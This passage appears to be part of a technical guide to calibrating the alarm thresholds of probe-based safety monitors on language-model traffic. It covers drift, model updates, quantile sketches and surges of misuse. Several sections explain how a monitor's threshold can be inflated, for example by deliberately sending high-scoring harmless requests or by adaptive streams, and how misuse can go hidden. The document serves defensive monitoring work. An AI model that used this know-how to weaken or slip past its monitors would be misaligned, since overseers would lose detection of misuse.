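| Update | Comparisons | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization: storing numbers with fewer bits | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA: fine-tuning through small added matrices | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the model's weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
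| QLoRA: LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal data were affected most, with large performance drops in 57% of comparisons, versus 8% for probes that distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones. At a strict 1% false-alarm rate, the median harmfulness probe also caught 10 percentage points fewer positive examples after an update.

These results measure how well the probe separates the two groups, but a frozen threshold can fail even when the separation is intact. AUC doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. An update that added 0.5 logits to every score would therefore leave Duan's figures unchanged, although the same shift raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.19% in the earlier P-square example. Measuring detection at a fixed 1% false-alarm rate also misses such a shift, because it assumes a threshold fitted to the updated model. So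 the good results for quantization don't justify keeping the old threshold.

The damage to the probe is often repairable. Probes retrained on the updated model regained 98% of the lost AUC in the median case, which suggests that the information was still in the activations but had moved. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a matrix that maps the new activations onto the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the result. In a separate set of 216 comparisons, 105 needed no repair and this method fixed the other 111. The standard was lenient, since regaining half of the lost AUC counted as a fix. But the personal-data probes, which had lost the most, returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Deliberately mismatching the pairs of activations made the scores much worse, so the fit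 had learned a real relationship between the two versions' activations.

Duan could also predict part of the damage from facts known before an update, such as the layer and the geometry of the original activations. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was around 0.7, good enough to decide which probes to check first. The threshold still has to be recalibrated from scratch after the repair, because the mapped activations only approximate the old ones and a small shift in the tail is enough to change the false-alarm rate.

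### A threshold for each segment

Giving each segment its own threshold, set for the same alarm rate, keeps the overall rate constant when the traffic mix changes. Suppose the tails in the office and programming example fall by a factor of e per logit. Lowering the office threshold by 1.6 logits and raising the programming threshold by 0.8 gives each segment a rate of 0.1%, so any mixture of the two also has a rate of 0.1%.

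With this change, a request for malware in a programming session has to score 0.8 logits higher to raise an alarm, and office workers face five times as many false alarms as before. If nearly all misuse occurs in programming sessions, setting equal false-alarm rates may be a poor use of the reviewers' time.

But pooled rates can hide large differences between groups. One of Gao's text-based comparison monitors raised two false alarms on AgentDojo, both in cases set in the messaging program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on the Slack cases. With so few cases, Gao rightly declined to certify separate rates.

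Setting a separate threshold for each segment requires more data. By the 1/√r rule for calibration sets, 5% precision requires 400 exceedances, which at a 0.1% target means collecting 400,000 exchanges in every segment.

| Equal segments in the deployment | Exchanges a day in each | Time to collect 400 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 4.8 hours |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 9.6 hours |
| 10 | 200,000 | 2 days |
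| 100 | 20,000 | 20 days |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 days |

Memory becomes a limit only with many more segments. At about 5 kB per sketch, 2,000 segments take roughly 11 MB. Memory would be a problem with a sketch for each of 100 million users, and *SQUAD* (2022) addresses that kind of problem by keeping full sketches only for the most frequent sources and sampling from the others.

Data from large segments can help set thresholds for small ones. Building on the Iris probe's two reference thresholds, an operator can estimate a reference for each segment at a less extreme quantile, such as 99%, and then one common offset for all segments at the target rate. A segment with 1,000 exchanges a day needs 40 days to collect 400 scores above its 99% quantile, compared with 400 days at 99.9%. The method assumes that the tails have the same shape above the references, which an operator should check on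 the larger segments.

Alternatively, the operator keeps one threshold but recalculates it whenever the mix changes. If w₁ and w₂ are the current shares of two segments, and S₁(t) and S₂(t) are the shares of their benign scores above t, the program solves

w₁ S₁(t) + w₂ S₂(t) = α

The program can estimate the tails S₁ and S₂ from weeks of history, and the shares from very little data. A thousand exchanges, which arrive in 43 seconds, are enough to estimate programming's share at 70%, give or take about 1.5 points. The program can then raise the threshold by 0.47 logits at once, hours before it has enough new exceedances to justify the change directly. This option seems underrated, but it fails if the new programmers behave differently from the old ones.

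### Making an estimator forget

P-square and ordinary sketches count all scores equally, so the threshold responds more slowly each week. The simplest remedy is to discard everything and restart. This suits a model update, because the operator knows when it happens and the old scores are on a different scale. The new version can start with a small share of the traffic. At 5%, it handles 100,000 exchanges a day and needs four days to produce 400 exceedances.

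The operator can handle unannounced changes by estimating the threshold from a sliding window of recent scores. Shortening the window reduces the threshold's lag behind the change but makes it noisier. The table shows the errors from noise and lag for a 0.1% target, assuming that benign scores rise steadily by 0.1 logits a day and that, in the upper tail, the fraction of scores above a threshold falls by a factor of e per logit.

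| Window | Exceedances | Relative error from chance | Relative error from lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 100 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 4.8 hours | 400 | 5% | 1% |
| 24 hours | 2,000 | 2.2% | 5% |
| 5 days | 10,000 | 1% | 27% |

At this speed of drift, a window of about 11 hours gives the smallest combined error. If the drift were ten times as fast, the best window would be 2.4 hours.

Daily cycles complicate the choice of window. In the earlier example, where scores are 1 logit higher from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., a 24-hour window gives a false-alarm rate of 0.146% by day and 0.054% by night. With a five-hour window, the rate jumps to 0.27% just after 9 a.m., because the window contains only night-time scores. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) addresses the related problem of choosing a reference period, and suggests using the same hours on several preceding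 days. A threshold from those hours would follow the daily cycle but would react to other changes a day or more late.

The simplest way to build a window is to start a new sketch every hour, merge the latest 24 to read the threshold, and delete the oldest. The window then moves in steps of an hour, which rarely matters. The same hourly sketches can be merged to cover the last three hours or the last week, so the operator doesn't have to choose one window length in advance. Plain histograms are even easier to use because the program can add the newest hour's counts to a running total and subtract the oldest hour's.

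Exponential decay replaces the sharp edge of the window with gradually falling weights. A score of age a has weight e^(−a/τ), where τ is a time constant. A decaying estimate has about the same chance error, and the same lag behind a steady drift, as a sliding window of length 2τ, so a τ of 2.4 hours matches the 4.8-hour window. With a histogram, the program can approximate this decay by multiplying all the counts by 0.66 once an hour. *Exponentially decayed aggregates on data streams* (Cormode, Korn and Tirthapura, 2008) extends the q-digest, an older quantile sketch, to handle exponentially decayed weights.

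Continually reducing every stored weight is awkward when a sketch holds many of them. *Forward decay* (Cormode, Shkapenyuk and colleagues, 2009) instead fixes a starting time, called the landmark, and gives later scores larger weights, so the old weights never have to change. Only the ratios between weights affect a quantile, and exponential decay gives the same ratios either way, as *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (2019) notes. The same paper warns that the growing weights can cause numerical problems. With a τ of 2.4 hours, they exceed the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about nine days and the largest 64-bit one after 71. Before then, the program has to divide the stored weights by a large number and move the landmark.

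### Sketch algorithms for sliding windows

Hourly sketches drop old scores an hour at a time. Other sketches move the window with every score. *Approximate Counts and Quantiles over Sliding Windows* (Arasu and Manku, 2004) gives methods for windows that hold a fixed number of scores and for windows whose size varies, such as one covering the last 24 hours. *Online Algorithm for Approximate Quantile Queries on Sliding Windows* (2016) adapts the Greenwald–Khanna summary by replacing its counters with ones that can drop old scores from their counts. For traffic on many servers, *Sketch-based Querying of Distributed Sliding-Window Data Streams* (2012) introduces a sketch whose local copies combine into one for the whole window, with a small error.

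In *Approximate Quantiles for Datacenter Telemetry Monitoring* (2019), Lim, Hassan and colleagues compare their own method, AOMG, with Arasu and Manku's at the 99.9% quantile. AOMG divides the window into parts, calculates the exact quantile of each part, and averages the results. On response times between servers in a Microsoft data centre, with windows of 128,000 values in eight parts, AOMG's estimate was wrong by 4.4% on average and Arasu and Manku's by 76%. Rank errors matter more for a false-alarm rate, and these were 0.01 percentage points for AOMG and 0.05 for the older method, or 10% and 50% of a 0.1% target. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older method, because Lim and colleagues set its limit on rank error to 1.5%, fifteen times the target. Its actual rank error was far below that limit.

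Averaging quantiles is risky when the parts are small. If each part has 1,000 exchanges, its threshold is its second-highest score. For an exponential tail with a scale of 1 logit, the average of these thresholds is 0.42 logits too low, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.15% however many parts there are. Bursts also make averaging risky, because one unusual hour can contain most of the window's highest scores. Lim and colleagues therefore also keep some of the highest values from each part. Keeping enough of them makes the quantile exact, which for a 24-hour window in the deployment takes 24 hourly lists of 2,001 scores, or 192 kB.

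An exact window that moves with every score needs to store even less. The program can delete a score as soon as 2,001 later ones are higher, because that score can never again be among the window's top 2,001. On steady traffic, this leaves about 16,000 scores with their arrival times. An operator with one threshold and one central stream therefore doesn't need the approximate window algorithms, which are more useful for computing many quantiles of a much larger stream.

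### Detecting a change

An operator who keeps the threshold fixed needs to know when it has become wrong. The most common drift detectors, ADWIN and the Page–Hinkley test, normally track a model's error rate and so need labels. Pinto and colleagues built SAMM to monitor payment-fraud models whose labels arrive weeks late, so it uses only the models' scores. It compares a histogram of scores from the latest half-day or so with one from the three days before, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical histograms and largest when they don't overlap. SAMM raises an alert when the divergence is high relative to its past values, for example above their 95% quantile, which it estimates with another streaming algorithm. It then trains a second model to distinguish the recent transactions from the earlier ones, and gives a human analyst a report of the features that best separate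 them. Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on five datasets with more than 22 million transactions and sent 100 reports to fraud experts, who found the detected events useful.

Comparing whole histograms is a poor way to detect changes that affect an extreme threshold. Suppose the share of scores above the threshold doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and nothing else changes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which Pinto and colleagues also tried, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here 0.1 percentage points. When half a day of the deployment's traffic is compared with three days of it, the gap would need to reach about 0.15 points to be significant at the 5% level. The test would probably miss the change, even though the number of alarms in that half-day doubled from 1,000 to 2,000.

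Counting alarms is far more sensitive. If 83 are expected per hour and the exchanges are independent, a rule that fires at 116 or more would go off by chance about once in four months. It would almost certainly catch a doubling within the first full hour, but would take around 16 hours on average to catch a 20% rise. With a cumulative sum, the program adds the number of alarms minus 91 to a running total each hour, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and fires when it reaches 35. This catches the 20% rise in about five hours, with chance alerts similarly rare. The Page–Hinkley test works in much the same way, and an operator could apply it to alarms instead of errors.

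Real exchanges are not independent, though. With the variance factor of 2.9 calculated earlier, the count would exceed 116 by chance about every two days. It is better to set the limits from several weeks of actual counts, separately for each hour of the day.

Alarm counts can't show that the scores have shifted if the threshold adjusts to keep the counts constant. Lim and colleagues use a test that doesn't depend on the threshold. The test takes a sample of the highest values from each of two neighbouring parts of the window and compares every value in one sample with every value in the other. It adds 1 to a total when the later value is higher and subtracts 1 when it is lower. A total far from zero means the tail has moved. The two parts should contain the same number of exchanges, because a busy hour produces higher top scores even when nothing else has changed.

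### Automatic updates or a reviewed threshold

Continuous updating keeps the number of alarms much steadier. When programming rises from 40% to 70% of traffic, the threshold must rise by 0.47 logits. The constant-step rule, with steps of 0.01 logits, reaches the new threshold after about 47 extra alarms. With a fixed threshold, the hourly alarm count signals the change within an hour or two, but if the review then takes a day, reviewers receive about 1,200 extra alarms.

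An automatic rule also adapts to every change, including a surge of misuse, and it can hide a broken probe. Suppose fine-tuning makes the probe's scores unrelated to harm. The rule finds the new 99.9% quantile, and the monitor still produces 2,000 alarms a day, all of them uninformative. A fixed threshold would probably have produced too many alarms or too few, and someone would have investigated. A fall in the number of alarms deserves the same attention as a rise, although reviewers are less likely to complain about it.

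A reasonable compromise is to let the threshold adjust automatically within a band, say 0.3 logits on either side of the last value a person approved, and to require a review when it reaches the edge. With steps of 0.01 logits, the ordinary jitter of 0.07 would rarely take it that far. Larger moves need an explanation, such as a new customer or a changed product. A model update should always lead to a review, because its timing is known and Duan's results suggest that fine-tuning often damages probes.

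The review also has to cover the detection rate, because counting alarms on unlabelled traffic doesn't measure it. The direct way to measure it is to run a stored set of attacks through each new version of the model. Three hundred attacks are enough to notice a fall in detection from 90% to 80%, if they resemble current attacks.

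## When the scores are not a fair sample of benign traffic

A stored set of attacks can be used to measure how well a monitor detects misuse, but not how much misuse its traffic contains. That amount matters because a threshold that tracks unlabelled traffic controls the total alarm rate, not the false-alarm rate. With the total held fixed, each harmful exchange that scores above the threshold reduces the number of false alarms by one.

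In the earlier formula for the alarm rate, π is the harmful share of traffic. If B(t) and H(t) are the shares of benign and harmful scores above a threshold t, setting the alarm rate to α gives a false-alarm rate of

B(t) = α − π/(1 − π) × (H(t) − α)

This is below the target whenever harmful exchanges are more likely than average to raise an alarm, as they are with any useful probe. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved that nearly the same expression is an upper limit for conformal calibration on a set that contains some unnoticed outliers. Harmful scores in the calibration data therefore reduce false alarms but cause the monitor to miss more attacks.

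### A surge that the threshold hides

Suppose that 0.02% of the 2 million daily exchanges in the hypothetical deployment are harmful and the monitor catches 80% of them. With an alarm rate of 0.1%, 320 of the day's 2,000 alarms are true and 1,680 are false. Misuse then rises tenfold, to 0.2% of traffic, or 4,000 harmful exchanges a day. A threshold that holds the alarm rate at 0.1% still allows only 2,000 alarms, so the monitor can catch at most half of the misuse, even if every alarm is true.

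The actual share depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the benign tail falls by a factor of e per logit and that harmful scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 logits.

| Exchanges per day | Before the surge | Surge, fixed threshold | Surge, threshold follows traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Caught | 320 | 3,200 | 1,770 |
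| Missed | 80 | 800 | 2,230 |
| False alarms | 1,680 | 1,680 | 230 |
| All alarms | 2,000 | 4,880 | 2,000 |

The threshold rises by 2 logits, and the share of misuse caught falls from 80% to 44%. With constant steps of 0.01 logits, most of the rise happens in about six hours. The hourly alarm count doubles to about 165 at first but falls back to near 100 by the fourth hour, so someone who looks only at daily totals would see about 2,200 alarms on the first day and 2,000 a day after that. A fixed threshold would have produced 4,880 alarms a day.

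Reviewers can still see the surge, because the share of alarms they confirm as misuse jumps from 16% to 88%. An operator with 21 reviewers might prefer the moving threshold, which gives them only the 2,000 most suspicious exchanges. That choice is defensible if someone knows about the other 2,230. The moving threshold makes much less sense for alarms that block a response automatically, since nobody has to review each block.

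### How far harmless requests can move a threshold

Harmless requests with high scores have a similar effect. If a new security company adds 500 of them a day, all well above a threshold that follows the traffic, the threshold rises by 0.34 logits for everyone, and the monitor catches 75% of the misuse instead of 80%. People who want a laxer monitor could also send such requests on purpose. Extreme thresholds are especially vulnerable because so few scores determine them.

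Estimators differ in how much one score can move them. The next table shows the effect of one extra score 10 logits above the threshold, with the same benign tail and a 0.1% target. Every estimator except the fitted curve has already processed a day of traffic.

| Estimator | Rise in the threshold | Does a still higher score have more effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the day's scores | 0.0005 logits | No |
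| Shrinking steps of 1,000/n | 0.0005 logits | No |
| P-square | 0.0007 logits | Slightly, if it is a new maximum |
| t-digest, arcsine function, compression 100 | 0.004 logits | Yes |
| Constant steps of 0.01 logits | 0.01 logits | No |
| Exponential curve fitted to the top 2% of 1,000 scores | 1.8 logits | Yes |
| Adaptive conformal inference, γ = 0.005 | Unlimited for the next 799 exchanges | No |

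These values are calculated. The 1.8 logits apply to SPOT's first batch, because SPOT would leave such a score out of its fit once it was running. Constant steps are twenty times as sensitive as sorting a whole day because their memory is only 100,000 scores. Many scores together can still have a large effect, even if each has a small one.

### Streams that react to the monitor

The guarantees of most randomised sketches, including ReqSketch, can fail if the data depend on the sketch's random choices. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, survey what happens when earlier outputs influence later inputs and create such a dependence. They stress that this can happen without malice. In a monitor, a user whose harmless request was blocked will often reword it and try again, so the threshold affects which scores arrive next.

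Random sampling is the simplest case. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, considered an adversary who sees the current sample before choosing each new value. In theory such an adversary can make the final sample consist of exactly the lowest values in the stream, but this takes numbers with an unrealistic number of digits. If only U different values are possible, a fixed-size random sample of

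k = 2 (ln U + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

values keeps every rank error within ε with probability 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does. For a 0.1% alarm rate the rank error should be no more than about 0.01%. With 32-bit scores and 99% confidence, the formula then asks for 5.5 billion stored values, far more than the day's 2 million exchanges. The result is reassuring for medians and of no use for an extreme threshold.

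Deterministic methods avoid the problem because, as Ben-Eliezer and Yogev point out, any deterministic algorithm that is correct on every fixed stream is also correct on a stream that depends on its earlier outputs. This covers sorting, plain histograms, the exact list of highest scores and the Greenwald–Khanna summary. It doesn't cover the t-digest, which has no such guarantee and for which Cormode and colleagues constructed inputs that produce very large errors. For randomised sketches, Woodruff and Zhou describe general repairs that limit how much the outputs reveal about the random choices, for example by running several copies and switching to a new one when the answer has changed noticeably.

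But robustness in this sense means only that the algorithm returns the correct quantile of the scores it received. If someone has inflated those scores, even exact sorting returns an inflated threshold.

### Scores that a block prevents

When an alarm stops a response, no further scores are recorded, so the operator knows that the exchange crossed the threshold t but not how high its maximum would have gone. The current alarm rate and all quantiles below t are still correct, because the exchanges that stayed below t ran to the end. Quantiles above t are incorrect because they depend on the maxima that were cut short.

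Suppose that benign traffic drifts and the alarm rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Returning to 0.1% now requires a threshold 0.69 logits higher. Suppose also that blocked exchanges exceed the old threshold by an exponentially distributed amount, averaging only 0.3 logits, before generation stops. Sorting the recorded maxima then raises the threshold by 0.21 logits and leaves the alarm rate at 0.16%. Each further update closes 30% of the remaining gap on a logarithmic scale, so an operator who sorts every night needs six nights to come within 10% of the target. The constant-step rule avoids this problem because it uses only whether a score crossed the threshold.

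Survival analysis has standard corrections for observations that end early, but they need some observations that continue past the same point, and here every exchange that reaches the threshold is stopped. The operator can create such observations by letting the model finish blocked responses without showing them to the user. For 2,000 blocked responses of at most 1,000 tokens, this adds no more than 0.1% to the day's token count. However, the model then generates the text that the monitor was meant to prevent, and the method doesn't work for agents whose next step would change something in the world. It also can't complete a blocked session, because the user never sent the later messages.

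### Scores that a queue drops

Other scores go missing because the monitor can't keep up. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes inside the software that serves language models. A probe can run inline, where it can stop a response before the next token, or asynchronously, where each request's activations wait in their own queue. The queue holds 32 entries by default, and when it is full the library discards the oldest.

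In a test on the small model GPT-2, Khatri slowed an asynchronous probe to 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice the time the model took per token, and shortened the queue to four entries. Of 1,008 activations, the default policy lost 529. An alternative policy, which discards the newest entries, lost 505. A third, which makes the model wait for the probe, lost none but cut generation speed by 53%. The library counted every loss. With probes of ordinary speed, no queue held more than one entry.

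The losses don't affect all traffic equally. A response of 30 tokens fits in the default queue and loses nothing even if the probe stalls completely, while a long response during a busy hour may lose half its scores. Isolated spikes disappear more often than sustained rises, because one surviving token from a long suspicious passage is enough to raise the alarm. If half the tokens are missing at random and every crossing is a single token, the recorded alarm rate is half the true one. A threshold calibrated on such hours would be 0.69 logits too low for the exponential tail, and the false-alarm rate would be 0.2% once the load eased.

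Timeouts can also produce alarms that have no score. The library lets an operator set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether a timeout stops the response or lets it continue. Stopping is the cautious choice for a safety monitor, but an adaptive rule that counted those stops as exceedances would raise the threshold whenever a server was slow. The program should count these stops separately and store with each exchange how many of its tokens the probe scored. Discarding all incomplete exchanges from the calibration data would remove mostly long ones.

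### Labels from an audit

Reviewers can measure the false-alarm rate directly, with fairly little work, by checking a random sample of alarms. In the example before the surge, they would review 400 of the day's 2,000 alarms and find that 84% are false, give or take about 2 percentage points. At five minutes each, the reviews take 33 hours. Nearly all traffic is benign, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.084%, and the operator can lower the threshold by 0.17 logits to use the whole allowance.

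Missed misuse is much harder to find, because only 80 of the 1,998,000 exchanges below the threshold are harmful, or about one in 25,000. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) gives a general method. An expert labels every input the system flags as unfamiliar and a random share p of the rest. Each unfamiliar input found in the random share is counted 1/p times. The paper calls an unfamiliar input that the system fails to flag a "false positive", so its false-positive rate corresponds to the share of misuse missed here. The estimate of this rate is unbiased, and the best threshold by this measure doesn't change when unfamiliar inputs become more common, unlike a quantile of unlabelled traffic.

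They also give an error margin that holds for all times and all L candidate thresholds at once:

√( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] ), with c = 1 − β + β/p²

N is the number of unfamiliar inputs found so far, and β is the share of them that came from the random audit. In the paper's synthetic test, 20% of the inputs were unfamiliar. If only 0.02% are unfamiliar, the margin is too wide to be useful. If reviewers label all alarms and 2,000 random quiet exchanges a day, p is 0.1% and the audit finds a missed attack about every twelve days. For 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, c is then about 250, and the margin would take more than two and a half years to shrink to 20 percentage points.

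*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method by retraining the scoring function on the labels. Its guarantee uses only labels collected after the latest retraining, so the count of usable labels restarts with every new probe.

Auditing more heavily where misses are likely finds more of them. In the example, 67 of the 80 missed attacks score within 2 logits of the threshold, together with about 10,700 benign exchanges. Reviewing a random tenth of that band takes 90 hours and finds six or seven missed attacks on average, while the same number of reviews spread over all quiet traffic would find 0.04. However, this approach still rarely finds attacks with very low scores, and a clever attacker's requests are likely to be among them.

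### Leaving confirmed misuse out

The labels on alarms have a second use. Bashari and colleagues label the highest scores in the calibration set, remove only the confirmed outliers, and then calculate the threshold from the rest. They compared this with other methods on six image collections, with a 1% target and 5% outliers in the calibration data:

| Calibration data | False-alarm rate | Outliers caught, relative to no cleaning |
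|---|---|---|
| Not cleaned | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Highest 5% of scores deleted without labels | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Highest 50 scores labelled, confirmed outliers removed | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| 50 random items labelled, only the benign ones kept | 0% | 0 |
| Benign items only (needs perfect labels) | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Fifty targeted labels recovered most of the performance lost to the outliers. Labels chosen at random were useless, because fifty are too few to estimate a 1% threshold.

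Deleting high scores without labels looks effective in the last column only because the threshold is far too low. In a monitor, the error would also build up. If a program deleted each day's alarms before calculating the next day's threshold, an alarm rate of 0.1% would double after one day and reach 1% after nine.

The guarantee of Bashari and colleagues allows as many labels as there are scores in the target share. In the deployment, that is 2,000 a day, about the number of alarms reviewers already handle. During the tenfold surge, labelling the top 2,000 exchanges and removing the confirmed misuse would limit the threshold's rise to 0.6 logits instead of 2. The monitor would catch 71% of the misuse instead of 44%, with about 3,800 alarms a day. All of this depends on correct labels, and a reviewer who marks awkward but legitimate requests as misuse will raise the false-alarm rate.

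### Limits on what can move the threshold

Labels arrive slowly, so an operator also needs limits that work without them, such as a cap on each account's weight in the estimate. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a simpler detector, which compares new data with a running average, and proves that limiting one party's share of the traffic also limits how far that party can shift the average. If each account can contribute at most 20 exceedances a day, the security company with 500 high-scoring requests raises the threshold by only 0.01 logits. The requests still raise alarms, so reviewers get about 2,480 a day instead of 2,000. A person with several accounts can also get around the cap if the operator can't tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

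Keeping the threshold within 0.3 logits of the last approved one, as suggested earlier for drift, helps here too. During the surge, the monitor would still catch 76% of the misuse, but it would raise 4,260 alarms a day, enough to need 44 reviewers instead of 21. The top of the band should never exceed the highest threshold at which the monitor still catches an acceptable share of the stored attacks. With this limit, both surges and harmless drift lead to a visible shortage of reviewers rather than a hidden loss of detection.

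Delaying updates gives people time to notice problems. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and stopping updates when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit. Like requiring approval for larger changes, this slows the response to legitimate shifts. In the earlier programming example, a day's review led to 1,200 extra alarms.

The safeguard that needs the least computation is a separate alarm on the rate at which scores exceed a fixed reference threshold. The program compares every score with this reference as well as with the live threshold, which takes one extra comparison and a counter. In the surge, the reference count rises from 83 to about 203 an hour and stays there, however the live threshold adapts. If crossing the live threshold triggers a block, the reference must be at or below the live threshold, because scores above the blocking threshold are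 incomplete.

The count alone can't show whether misuse or harmless traffic caused the rise, but reviewing a small random sample can. Of 50 randomly chosen exchanges above the reference, about 33 would be harmful if misuse caused the rise, but only about three if benign traffic did. If the cause is benign, the next thing to check is how many accounts the extra exchanges come from. If they come from a handful of accounts, the weight of those accounts should be capped, while thousands of accounts probably mean a new product or a new kind of customer, and then the threshold should move.

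## The methods compared on one deployment

The caps, bands and reference counts work with any estimator, so an operator can choose one based on its memory use, merging, accuracy and speed of recovery. If 50 servers share the hypothetical deployment's 2 million daily exchanges equally, each handles 40,000 a day, and about 40 of them score above a threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

### Six methods side by side

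The table assumes that exchanges reach the servers at random and at a constant rate, that all are benign, and that their scores are independent. It also assumes that the share of scores above a threshold falls by a factor of e for each logit the threshold rises. Sorting and the three sketches cover the latest 24 hours. Every hour, each server sends its scores or a sketch to a central program, which merges them and keeps 24 hourly summaries. The t-digest uses a logarithmic scale function and a final compression of 100. ReqSketch counts the scores above the threshold to within 5% of the true count, and KLL, the additive-error sketch, counts them to within 1% of the total number of scores. P-square has run for one day from a sorted start, and the constant-step rule uses steps of 0.01 logits.

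| Method | Central memory | Merging across servers | Error at a 0.1% target, besides chance | False alarms a day | Recovery after a rise of 1 logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sorting | 8 MB | Exact | None | 1,910–2,090 | 20 hours |
| P-square | 160 bytes | Impossible; every score goes to one estimator | Small by calculation, no proven limit | 1,900–2,100 | 2–3 days |
| t-digest | about 25 kB | Works well, no guarantee | 2–6% too few alarms | 1,800–2,050 | 20 hours |
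| ReqSketch | at most 210 kB | Guaranteed | Up to 5% either way | 1,800–2,200 | 20 hours |
| KLL | about 100 kB | Guaranteed | Up to 1 percentage point either way | 0–22,000 | Unpredictable |
| Constant steps | 4 bytes | Servers send two counts a minute | 7% jitter | 1,740–2,300 | 2.3 hours |

The figures in the table are calculated, except for the sketch sizes used in the memory column. The false-alarm column shows how many false alarms a day the threshold would produce if it stayed fixed. It includes each method's own error and two standard deviations of chance variation, but not the ordinary day-to-day variation of about 45 alarms. Recovery ends when the threshold is within 0.1 logits of its new correct value.

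The sketch sizes are for about a million values. In Apache DataSketches' *Accuracy with Random Shuffled Streams*, the smaller of two ReqSketch settings took 8,676 bytes. The table assumes that this setting meets the 5% limit. In *An Experimental Analysis of Quantile Sketches over Data Streams*, Fernando, Bindra and Daudjee measured 4.2 kB for a KLL sketch with an expected rank error of 0.97%.

KLL's rank error of one percentage point is harmless at the median, but at a 0.1% target it allows any false-alarm rate from zero to 1.1%. At 1.1%, the monitor would raise 22,000 alarms a day and need 229 reviewers instead of 21. At the lower end, it would never raise an alarm. The threshold shown on a dashboard would look plausible in both cases.

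The actual error is usually far below the limit, but still too large. Lim and colleagues tested three methods with an additive error limit of 1.5% at the 99.9% quantile of Microsoft's network delays and search response times. The methods' average rank errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 percentage points. An error of 0.07 points, typical of these results, would give the deployment either 600 or 3,400 alarms a day, depending on the direction of the error.

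The differences in memory are less important than they look. One server produces 1,667 exchange scores in an hour, and these take up 6.7 kB, which is less than the ReqSketch measured by Apache DataSketches. A sketch saves memory only when it summarises many more scores than it stores, and one server produces too few in an hour for that.

Recovery depends much more on the window than on the algorithm. After benign scores rise by 1 logit, a 24-hour window produces about 1,160 extra alarms before the old scores leave it, while the constant-step rule produces about 100. P-square has no window, so it takes two to three times as long to recover as it has already been running. After a month without a restart, recovery would take two to three months.

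Each server could also set its own threshold, without any merging. With 40 exceedances each, the servers' false-alarm rates would vary by about 16%, but these variations would mostly cancel, leaving the total close to 2,000 false alarms a day. But one server might block a request that another would let through.

### Benchmarks in running systems

In a 2023 paper at EDBT, a database conference, Fernando and colleagues compared five sketches: KLL, ReqSketch, DDSketch, UDDSketch and Moments Sketch, which stores sums of powers of the values and reconstructs a distribution from them. They measured accuracy in Apache Flink, a stream-processing system, and speed in separate Java programs. Each window lasted 20 seconds and held about a million values. The data came from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, a uniform distribution, New York taxi fares and household electricity use.

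The highest quantile tested was 99%. On the Pareto data, KLL's estimate of that quantile was off by 12.8% on average, while the other sketches were much more accurate. In that distribution, the share of values above a threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the threshold, so a threshold 12.8% too low would give an alarm rate of about 1.15% instead of 1%. That difference of 0.15 percentage points is well within KLL's limit on rank error, but the same error would be larger than a target alarm rate of 0.1%.

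Speed matters little in choosing among the sketches for this purpose. All five took less than 0.2 microseconds to add a value, so adding the deployment's 2 billion daily token scores would take less than seven minutes of processor time. Merging two sketches took under a millisecond. DDSketch added values fastest and Moments Sketch merged fastest, but Moments Sketch was less accurate on the real data.

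To test late arrivals, Fernando and colleagues delayed each value at random by an average of 150 milliseconds, and Flink dropped the values that missed their window. About 2% were lost, and errors rose slightly. These delays were unrelated to the values, but in a monitor the exchanges that finish late are often the longest, and long exchanges tend to have higher maxima. If the missing 2% were ten times as likely to cross the threshold as the rest, a threshold set without them would give a false-alarm rate of 0.118% instead of 0.1%.

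In another test, the distribution changed halfway through two million values. Most sketches had trouble only at the median, which lay exactly where the two distributions met. Łukasiewicz and colleagues compared SplineSketch with t-digest, KLL and a variant of Greenwald–Khanna in similar tests on 100 million values. Both studies estimated quantiles of all the data, old and new together. A sketch can estimate these perfectly and still give a poor threshold for the new traffic.

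Tests at the 99.9% quantile are rare. Apart from the one by Lim and colleagues, the most useful comes from ClickHouse, a database company. In *Quantiles at scale*, Shi compared each estimate with the exact quantile, using 7.32 billion rows of the company's query logs. The table shows the largest error across four measurements, which included query duration and memory use. The last column gives the largest change in percentage error at any tested quantile after repeated merging.

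| Method | Error at 99% | Error at 99.9% | Largest change after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDSketch | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0 |
| Histogram of values rounded to bfloat16 | 0.56% | 0.60% | 0 |
| ReqSketch | 0.37% | 0.99% | 3.9 points |
| t-digest | 0.42% | 1.22% | 0.2 points |
| Greenwald–Khanna | 2.36% | 17.0% | 0 |
| KLL | 5.22% | 31.0% | 11.2 points |
| Random sample | 19.5% | 79.8% | 13.5 points |

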